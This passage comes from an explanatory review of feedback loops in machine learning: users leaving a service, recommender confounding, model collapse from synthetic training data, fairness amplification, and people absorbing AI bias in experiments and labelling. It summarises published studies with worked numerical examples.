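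The paper finds that when no single rule works best for every group, there tend to be several stable outcomes, each favouring a different group. Separate rules for each group do not always help. If the available features cannot identify qualified people without error, a group with few qualified members can stay that way under a separate rule, when a shared rule would have raised its qualified share over time. In the model, subsidising the cost of becoming qualified, such as school fees, raised the disadvantaged group's qualified share. The paper contrasts this with subsidies for test preparation, which can raise scores without making anyone better qualified and which earlier research found could harm disadvantaged groups.

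### Users who leave

People can also respond by leaving. Speech-recognition products lose some speakers with foreign accents in this way, and Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out how the loss can grow. They describe the size of each group of users with this rule:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

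In the simplest version, the share of a group that leaves each round equals the model's error rate for that group. The group's size then settles at the number of new users per round divided by the error rate. With 1,000 new users per round, a group with a 10% error rate would settle at 10,000 users and one with a 20% error rate at 5,000. Even if two groups gain new users at the same rate, the one with twice the error rate ends up with half as many users.

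Retraining makes the difference larger. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, and a smaller group counts for less in the average. The next model therefore serves that group worse, and more of its members leave.

This can happen even to groups that start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that each started with 1,000 users and had 1,000 new users join per round, with a model that was initially accurate for both. By chance, slightly fewer users stayed in one group. The model then became more accurate for the larger group and less accurate for the smaller one. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group, and the model made many errors for the users who remained in it.

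Another of their examples shows why an equal split can be unstable. Half of the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, but the model must give everyone the same number. Its error for each user is the squared distance from what that user wants, and the share who stay is e^(−error). With equal groups, the best answer is 0, and 37% of each group stay. If the split shifts to 55% and 45% in favour of +1, the best answer is 0.1:

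Users who want +1: error (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so 44% stay
Users who want −1: error (1 + 0.1)² = 1.21, so 30% stay

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that in this case any small imbalance grows, and that the only other equilibria are models that serve just one of the groups. The equal split would be stable if people were less ready to leave, or if improving the model for one group harmed the other less. With absolute distance instead of squared distance, the best answer jumps to +1 as soon as the group there has a majority, and no pattern of leaving can make the equal split stable.

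Their remedy is to minimise the worst group's error instead of the average. This would be simple if the developer knew who belonged to which group, but online services often lack this information. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the least favourable mix of users within a set distance of the real one. In practice, this gives more weight to the cases where the model's error is high. The developer only has to choose the size of the smallest group to protect. If that group makes up a share α of the users, the distance is:

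r = (1/α − 1)²

For a group with 20% of the users, r is (5 − 1)² = 16. The average error on the least favourable mix is then at least as high as the error of any group of that size or larger, so reducing it also limits the error of those groups. In the simulations, this kept the gap from growing, which ordinary training had not done. In a test of text autocompletion with paid online workers, it also made minority users more satisfied on average.

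The limit is most useful when errors differ more between groups than within them. If many of the high errors come from unusual individuals in every group, the method protects against mixes of users that do not correspond to any real group. It can also give extra weight to mislabeled cases, since a model's error on them is often high.

### Recommendations and what people choose

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs or products to show each user, then learn from what the users click, watch or buy. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes several biases in these records. Users can respond only to what they have seen, so a missing click may mean the user disliked a song or that the system never offered it (exposure bias). Items at the top of a list also get more clicks than equally good items further down (position bias). Pagan and colleagues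 note that the time a user spends on an item also depends on what the system recommended, even if the user's interests have not changed.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a system keeps training on such records. Their simulated users pick the item with the highest value of:

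how much the user expects to like it × (place in the list)^(−0.8)

An item in first place keeps its full value, while one in tenth place keeps about 16%. Suppose a user would rate one video 0.9 and another 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the better video is in tenth place and the worse one is in first, their values after this reduction are 0.14 and 0.20, so the user picks the worse one. The system records this choice as evidence of what the user likes.

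Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items appeared at every step. Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with two benchmarks, one that listed items in random order and one that used each user's true preferences. In one version, they trained the systems once, after 50 steps, and observed the next 50. In the other, they trained the systems after ten steps and retrained them at each of the remaining 90. They averaged the results over ten communities.

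The feedback loop made users' choices more alike, and more rounds strengthened the effect. People with similar tastes would choose similar items even with perfect recommendations. But according to *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool used to repeat the experiment, choices became more alike than they would have been if every user had received the recommendations that suited them best. Users whose choices became more alike also tended to get less value from them, so the loop harmed some users more than others.

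Chaney and colleagues kept every user's preferences fixed, so the convergence was in users' recorded choices, not their tastes. An analyst with only the records could easily conclude that people had come to like the same things. Testing a new system on the records would not reveal the problem either, because such tests favour systems that resemble the one that produced the data.

The loop also affects the people who make the videos, songs and products. De Pasquale and colleagues describe popularity bias, in which items that attract early clicks get recommended more and so get more clicks. Newcomers find it harder to get attention, and some creators move towards sensational formats known to attract it. The advantage of early clicks also helps explain why some people buy fake clicks.

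Better predictions would not solve this problem. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a ranking can turn a small difference in predicted interest into a large difference in attention. Suppose a system correctly predicts that a user would rate two songs 0.81 and 0.80. The song in second place keeps only 57% of its value under Chaney and colleagues' formula. If the system uses the same order for many users, the first song will get far more clicks, and a model that learns from clicks may treat the two songs as very different.

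Researchers have learned more about clicks than about fairness from tests on live platforms. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) reviewed 24 studies of remedies and found that most of the live tests used performance measures such as click rates. Such tests usually give some users a new version of the system and others the old one. If both versions retrain on everyone's clicks, each affects the other's data, and the test can miss part of the feedback loop, as the Los Angeles policing trial could.

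## What happens when model outputs become training data for later models?

In the loops described so far, a model influenced people, and records of those people went into the next training set. A model's outputs can also enter the training set directly, as synthetic data (data that a model generated or labelled). On a photo website, for example, some users write their own tags and others accept those a model suggests. If a developer later collects the photos to train a new model, the old model's mistaken tags look the same as tags written by people. As Taori and Hashimoto note, Google researchers worried years ago that their translation system would learn from its own translations online, so they began to watermark its output.

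### A ceiling on amplification

Taori and Hashimoto describe a loop in which each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. The next model trains on everything collected so far. The kind of picture stays the same from round to round, and only the labels can drift. Suppose a model's predictions are never more than δ more skewed than the data it trained on. Then, however many rounds follow:

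total amplification ≤ ((m + k) / m) × δ

If the one-round error is 2 percentage points and each round has 1,000 human and 4,000 model examples, the ceiling is 5 × 2 = 10 points. An even split between human and model examples lowers it to 2 × 2 = 4 points.

If the developer keeps only the newest round of data, the ceiling is 10 points. The first model is 2 points more skewed than the human labels. It supplies 80% of the next dataset, which is therefore 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points too skewed. The second model adds its own 2 points, for a total of 3.6, and the third reaches 0.8 × 3.6 + 2 ≈ 4.9. Each increase is 80% of the one before, so the total approaches 10 but never passes it. Skew grows more slowly if the developer keeps the older data. By Taori and Hashimoto's more detailed formula, if the dataset starts with 50,000 human examples, the ceiling after 90 of these rounds is only about 4.9 points.

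The proof requires the one-round error to stay within δ for any set of labels on the same kind of picture, and not to grow as the dataset grows. A model that samples its labels can meet the first condition if it has learned the frequencies well, but one that always picks the most likely label may not, as in the example of the nurses and doctors. The framework also assumes that people's labelling never changes and that the share of model labels stays constant. But as Taori and Hashimoto acknowledge, that share can rise quickly, and people post the outputs they like and discard the rest.

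### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the ceiling in three experiments. In the first, half the pictures showed dogs and the rest showed nine other kinds of object. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have had reason to keep retraining.

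The second experiment used the activity pictures on which the first model had already raised women's share from 70% to 90%. With a one-round error of 20 points, the ceiling is above 100% even when the model supplies only half of the new labels, so the formula does not usefully limit the bias. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% of the people as women when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. Activities associated with men also shifted towards men, so an average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

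In the third experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences for 13 rounds and wrote 80% of the new examples. The average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The rise with beam search exceeded the ceiling, which does not apply there because the one-round error is not guaranteed to stay small. Toxicity stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. The human text was already more toxic than the model's, so this drop moved the model further from its human data, in a direction most developers would welcome.

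Taori and Hashimoto then trained the beam-search model five times as long, so that it memorised more of its examples and behaved more like a sampler. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the share of memorised text rose from 11% to 25%, and the completions became less coherent.

### Why rare cases disappear

Taori and Hashimoto's loop receives new human labels in every round. Without them, a different problem appears, which researchers call model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when developers train models indiscriminately on other models' output, rare events vanish and the models' behaviour narrows.

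It can happen even if every model copies the frequencies in its data perfectly. Suppose one of 100 training texts is in a rare dialect. The model writes 100 new texts, each with a 1% chance of being in that dialect. The chance that none of them is:

0.99^100 = 37%

Once the dialect is missing from the new texts, a model trained only on them cannot bring it back. After five rounds, there is about a 73% chance that the dialect has disappeared. Its average share over many repeats is still 1%, because it becomes more common in a few of them. Sampling therefore causes no steady drift in one direction, but it can still eliminate rare cases.

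### Replacing real data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied to the early warnings. They argued that the experiments that produced collapse had thrown away the real data after the first round, whereas synthetic text on the web is added to the text already there. When they kept the real data and added each round's synthetic data to it, collapse no longer occurred.

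A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a researcher estimates average height from 100 real people. A computer then generates 100 new heights scattered around that estimate, the researcher makes a new estimate, and so on. If the new heights replace the old ones, each round adds a new random error of the same size. If the researcher adds the new heights to the old ones instead, the error from round t moves the estimate by only 1/t as much, and the average squared error grows as the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. The table gives the average squared error as a multiple of its value after the first round.

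| Data used | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data only | 10 | No limit |
| Real data plus all synthetic data | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| The same number of real people | 0.10 | 0 |

Whether the middle row counts as collapse depends on the definition. By Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, it avoids collapse because its error stops growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition the middle row has collapsed, since its error after ten rounds is about 15 times that of the bottom row. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulation produced a worse model than real data alone.

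The calculation also assumes random errors, which partly cancel, unlike a bias that always points the same way. If every model adds 2 points of skew and each round adds an equal batch of synthetic data to the original human data, the tenth model is skewed by 5.9 points and the hundredth by 10.4. The increases shrink, but their total has no limit. This agrees with Taori and Hashimoto's formula, which gives no ceiling when m is zero. Keeping old human data slows the growth of a bias, but only a continuing supply of new human data can cap it.

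By 2026, researchers largely agreed about what happens when training data is entirely synthetic or mostly real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data and that accumulating real data can reduce it. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), image-generation methods stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh and real.

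Researchers still dispute the cases in between. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Barzilai and Shamir's 2025 result that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that models need more human data than earlier work implied, and reports evidence that a small fixed share is not enough. *Context Collapse* cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

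*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that most remedies also assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the data, or has reliable labels. A developer who collects text from the web may not meet these conditions.

### When a group disappears

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, examined how these loops affect different groups. In some experiments, each classifier learned from labels produced by the previous one. In others, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's images. They used two datasets of digit images, in which colours represented two groups, and two datasets of face photographs.

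With classifiers alone, accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 rounds, and the differences between the groups grew. Adding generators usually made matters worse. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the smaller of the two gender groups eventually disappeared from the generated pictures.

An audit that relied on labels produced inside the loop would have missed the damage. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost 100% accurate, with almost no gap between groups, much as the lender's own records showed no gap in approvals. The decline appeared only when they tested the classifiers against the original data.

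The loop did not always favour the larger group. One set of digits turned into shapes that looked like an 8, but the balance between groups changed little. In FairFace, the other collection of faces, the pictures deteriorated but the groups stayed balanced. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which features will survive. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the collapse.

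They also tested a remedy inspired by algorithmic reparation, a proposal by Davis and colleagues to use models to redress past discrimination instead of merely treating groups alike. Their method, STAR, tries to give every combination of group and label an equal place in each batch of training examples. To fill a batch of 100, it draws a pool of 125 examples and takes up to 25 from each of the four combinations. It fills any remaining places at random. With an invented pool, this gives:

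| | Group A, yes | Group A, no | Group B, yes | Group B, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of 125 | 65 | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| Ordinary batch of 100 (average) | 52 | 28 | 12 | 8 |
| STAR batch of 100 (average) | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

One batch changes little, but each model's outputs help train the next, so the shift can build up over rounds. In the classifier experiments, STAR reduced unfairness on both sets of digits and on CelebA. On one set of digits, however, the groups' rates of favourable predictions kept converging after round 15 while their error rates, measured against the original labels, diverged. Wyllie and colleagues regard this as a conflict between goals, since a method designed to correct biased labels will appear to make errors when it is judged against those labels.

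STAR did not make the FairFace classifiers fairer. The first generator had produced too few usable faces of people who were not White, so STAR had too few to select from. STAR can also reuse the same scarce examples so often that they accumulate more labelling errors than others. STAR's benefit was smaller when half of the data was real, because the model's own labels then had less influence.

### Does fairness fail first?

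Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether a language model becomes more biased before it shows other signs of collapse. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion parameters, and 27,752 short human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. They first trained the model on these biographies, then trained it for five more rounds, each time on biographies written by the previous round's model.

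The model wrote the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued a human biography from roughly the first 30 words or word fragments, so only about half of the text was synthetic. In few-shot generation, it saw three human examples and wrote a whole new biography. Proskurina and colleagues also compared training the same model further in each round with starting afresh each time.

To measure bias, the researchers gave the model a human biography and two related professions, such as nurse and physician, and asked which profession was correct. They calculated an equal opportunity gap for each profession from the shares of correct answers for men and for women. The overall gap is the square root of the average squared gap, so a few large gaps can dominate it. The last column shows the seeded model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

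| Round | Gap: seeded, same model | Gap: few-shot, same model | Gap: few-shot, fresh start | Gap: human text only | MMLU: seeded, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 16.39 | 12.57 | 42.0% |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 16.44 | 11.31 | 39.5% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 18.15 | 12.44 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 19.66 | 12.57 | 33.8% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | 18.90 | – | 32.1% |

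With seeded generation, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow unnoticed while standard measures look good.

The perplexity result is weaker than it sounds because perplexity was measured on each round's own training text, which came from the previous model. A model can score well on such text because the text has become more predictable, even if the model has become worse at predicting human writing.

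The gap began to grow before the MMLU score changed, but it jumped to about 20 only after the score had fallen by more than 8 points. Synthetic text cannot explain the whole decline, because the MMLU score of the model trained repeatedly on human biographies also fell, to 34.6%. Narrow training on biographies seems to have reduced general knowledge in both cases.

With few-shot generation and the same model throughout, the gap rose to 18.82 and then fell almost to its starting point. The fall came from the model getting worse, not from a recovery. Its accuracy at choosing professions dropped from 80% to 72%, and its MMLU score fell to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. A model that guesses at random has no gap because it is equally inaccurate for every group.

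Attorneys and nurses account for much of the rise in the overall gap in the seeded experiment. The model had to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, and its advantage for male over female attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49 points. Its advantage for female over male nurses grew from 9 to 43 points. If these two gaps had stayed the same, the overall gap would have ended at 15.6 points instead of 19.38. Gaps for single professions also varied widely between rounds. The gap for physicians was 5 points in round 3, 44 in round 4 and 12 in round 5.

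Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one, the seeded model's score rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round but ended at 55.6%. On SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, its bias score doubled.

The better evidence for fairness collapse comes from the few-shot models that started afresh. Their gap rose to 18.90, while accuracy at choosing professions improved slightly, from 80.1% to 81.8%, and the MMLU score fell by only 5 points. The gap was above 13.18 in all 20 rounds of training on synthetic text, across the four combinations of methods, and below 13.18 in all four later rounds of training on human text. Synthetic biographies therefore seem to have increased this model's bias. Proskurina and colleagues caution that larger models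 may behave differently, and that they studied only gender and occupation in English.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

The effect on real language models depends partly on how much synthetic text developers collect. Four studies from 2026 estimated how much the web contains.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive but sampled more than 5 million pages in many languages and corrected for detection errors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined newly published English pages in the Internet Archive. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026)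 classified whole websites by testing 15 pages from each.

| Study | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new, written or substantially edited by AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, old and new, written or edited by AI | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages, written by or with AI | Mid-2025 | 35% |
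| He, Govindan and colleagues | Newly archived English sites with mostly AI text | Early 2026 | 20.9% |

New pages contain a larger share of machine-written text than the web as a whole, because most older pages predate ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues also found a share of more than a third among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But the Pew Research Center, which published the study, says that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random sample.

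Detection errors matter too. If a detector wrongly flags some human text and misses some machine text, the true share is:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of machine text caught − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages, has a false alarm rate of 1% and catches 60% of machine text. The true share is then (10% − 1%) / (60% − 1%), or about 15%. Visokay and colleagues made a similar but more elaborate correction, using two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They criticise the Pew study for reporting one detector's flags uncorrected. Their estimate for pages only in English was 32.8%, more than three times Pew's. Some of the difference may arise because they used a broader definition, which includes any text revised by a language model, and excluded very short pages. Their correction also depends on how closely the texts used to test the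 detectors resemble those on the web.

He, Govindan and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. It reached 25.0% for sites first archived in early 2025 and later dipped, which they suspect is because their detector cannot recognise newer models. When they built test sites with nine models released in 2026, the detector missed every site from five of them.

Machine-written text is also unevenly distributed. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. The share is 27.5% on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, and 11.6% on the most-linked. A developer who avoided machine-written text by favouring well-linked sites would also discard much of what ordinary people and small organisations write.

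If 35% of new training text were synthetic, Taori and Hashimoto's formula would put the ceiling at about 1.5 times the one-round error (1 / 0.65). That is far below the multiplier of 5 in their harsher experiments, but the comparison is rough because developers filter what they collect, the synthetic share of the web is still rising, and the text comes from many different models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, but they note that nobody yet knows whether training on output from a mixture of models causes the same decline as training a model on its own output.

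## How do people who use a biased model pass its bias on?

A model's bias can also return to the data through the people who use the model. Suppose a radiologist sees a program's assessment of a scan before recording a diagnosis, and the hospital later trains new software on that record. The radiologist can pass on an error by accepting a wrong suggestion. After months of using the program, the radiologist may also learn to read scans the way it does and repeat its errors on scans it never processed. This second kind of error is harder to trace because nothing in the record connects it to the program.

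### Sad faces

Glickman and Sharot looked for both effects in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024). In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. Most of this small bias came from the first block of trials, in which they answered "more sad" 56.72% of the time, and it shrank afterwards.

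Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again evenly split. It classified 65.33% of them as more sad, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. To find out why, they trained the same network on other sets of labels.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
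|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The network trained on random labels classified every array as "more sad", much like the classifier that labelled every ambiguous picture "nurse". Two datasets with the same bias can therefore produce very different models if people labelled one of them less accurately.

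In the last step, 50 new participants judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. They then judged 300 more, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in 32.72% of the cases where the network's answer was different and almost never when it was the same.

More importantly, participants became more likely to answer "more sad" even in their first answers, which they gave before they saw the network's. "More sad" made up 56.3% of these first answers on average, rising from 50.72% in the first of six blocks to 61.44% in the last. Participants could not have copied these answers from the network, so they must have learned the bias from earlier trials.

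### Learning from people instead

People did not pass the bias on to one another as the network did. Glickman and Sharot showed a new group 100 arrays along with answers from the original participants. This group then called 54.8% of new arrays more sad, not significantly different from the original participants' 53.08%. When 50 further people saw this group's answers instead of the network's, their own first answers hardly changed (50.6% more sad before the exercise and 51.45% during it). The network had seen far more examples than any person, but it also amplified the bias more than people did in a further experiment where both learned from identical data.

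The difference could have come from the advice itself or from what people believe about AI. Glickman and Sharot therefore told one group that the network's answers came from a person and told another that people's answers came from an AI.

| Real source of the advice | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
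| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points | 11.3% |

Participants' willingness to change their answers depended mainly on whether they thought the advice came from an AI. The bias they learned over time depended on both the actual source of the advice and how it was labelled. Glickman and Sharot suggest that an AI's answers are easier to learn from because they are more consistent than people's. Hiding that advice comes from an AI might therefore weaken its influence but would not remove it.

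### Accurate advice and generated pictures

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going from left to right. They worked with three simple programs, one at a time. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 percentage points too high, and one made errors just as large on average but in both directions.

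Participants again gave their own estimates first. With the biased program, these were 2.66 points too high, up from 0.62 at the start. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.03 to 13.48 points. The program with random errors had no significant effect on either measure, so people picked up the systematic error but not the noise. Participants thought the accurate program had affected them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

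In their third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.36% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.20% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.42% to 27.28%. No group saw a balanced set of managers, so the experiment cannot show whether a fairer image generator would have led people to choose the White man less often.

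None of these experiments completed the loop by training a new model on the answers of people who had learned the bias. The programs in the dots experiment followed fixed rules, and Stable Diffusion learned nothing from the participants. In the faces experiment, a bias of 3.1 points in the first group of people led to a bias of 6.3 points in the last, about double. A second round might not double it again, because how much bias the network adds depends on how noisy the new answers are. Glickman and Sharot also did not test whether the bias lasted once people stopped using the AI.

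### After the AI is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this over a short period in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether images contained more dark or light cells. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 images but was wrong about all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten images, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone.

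Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 people, added a second phase. The table gives error rates for the type of image that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

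People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes, as the last row shows. In the third experiment, 80.7% of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, but many followed it anyway.

The bias also spread to cases on which the AI had never given advice. Some images in the second phase had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was correct. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put an average of 2.91 out of five such images in the category that the AI's errors favoured, compared with 2.15 for people who had not used it.

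Vicente and Matute describe this as a long-term influence, but the second phase came straight after the first, so the results cover only minutes. There is some evidence from real clinics. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

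### Choosing between equal candidates

The medical task had right answers, which hiring decisions often lack. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as similarly good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

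The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. For moderate bias, they copied or reversed the racial preferences they had measured in three real language models. For severe bias, the simulated AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. After exclusions, they analysed 1,526 decisions. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer or nurse practitioner.

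| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. The recommendations influenced even those who rated them as poor. When a severely biased AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, they became about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates.

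Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always took two from one group and one from the other. If they favoured White candidates in 90% of decisions, White candidates got about 63% of the interview places, up from 50% without the AI. The candidates were also equally good, so the experiment shows that biased advice can sway a choice between similar candidates, but not that people would turn down a better candidate because of it.

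Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that such decisions produce biased outcomes that end up in the next model's training data. This is plausible, but the résumé experiment did not test it, because the experiment ended once participants had made their choices.

### When answers become labels

Labelling is the clearest example of the next link, from people's judgements to recorded data. Developers and researchers often save money by having a model suggest labels for people to check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators, who identified themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, in conversations recorded in New York and Boston. Five people labelled each passage, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

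Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. The annotators worked no faster but felt more confident. When the researchers evaluated the model against these labels, its score rose significantly because its own suggestions had influenced the labels, as in the experiments where classifiers looked almost perfect against labels from their predecessors. Many passages had several reasonable readings, so the new labels were not necessarily wrong. But if the model tended to miss a theme, the reference labels would be more likely to omit it too.

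In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn that agreement between annotators, a common check on labels, may overstate quality when the annotators have all seen the same machine suggestions. They cite Fort and Sagot (2010), who found that errors tend to be more systematic and less random when people correct a machine's labels than when they label from scratch. Machine suggestions could therefore reduce the number of errors in a dataset and still increase its bias.

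### Is human review a safeguard?

Many organisations count on a person to catch a model's mistakes. According to a 2024 Resume Builder survey cited by Wilson and colleagues, only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review.

Human review of an AI's advice can reduce errors or add them, depending on what it replaces. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the AI was wrong about every image of one type. People who saw its advice got 35% of those images wrong, while people working alone got 6% wrong. Human review therefore removed about two thirds of the errors the AI would have made by itself, but left almost six times as many as people made without the AI.

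Even incomplete review might break a loop. If 65% of the labels for a recognisable type of image are correct, a new model trained on them could still label all of those images correctly, as in the example of the mislabelled doctors. Review would not break the loop for the severely biased hiring advice, because participants followed it in about 90% of their decisions.

Who reviews a model's output and how the task is designed also affect how many errors get through. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. When participants had to supply the correct figure for every error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference.

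Warnings have had mixed results. In their 2026 paper, Vicente and Matute told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. This group misclassified 13% of the images on which the AI erred, compared with 29% for a group that received no such information. Participants who were told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is equivalent, misclassified 20%. But in a later experiment with 243 people, a general warning that AI can be biased made little difference while the advice was on screen.

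| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Used the AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| Never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

After the AI was switched off, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used it. The warning may therefore have helped people recover, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

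Another precaution is to show reviewers the model's answer only after they have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, did this to keep the first judgement independent. The model then caught some things that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish did not look vegetarian. But Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first, and their bias still grew over 300 trials. Annotators who work through thousands of texts could become more biased in the same way.

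People can also bring variety that models lack. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which participants took turns revising stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and models balanced creativity and diversity better.

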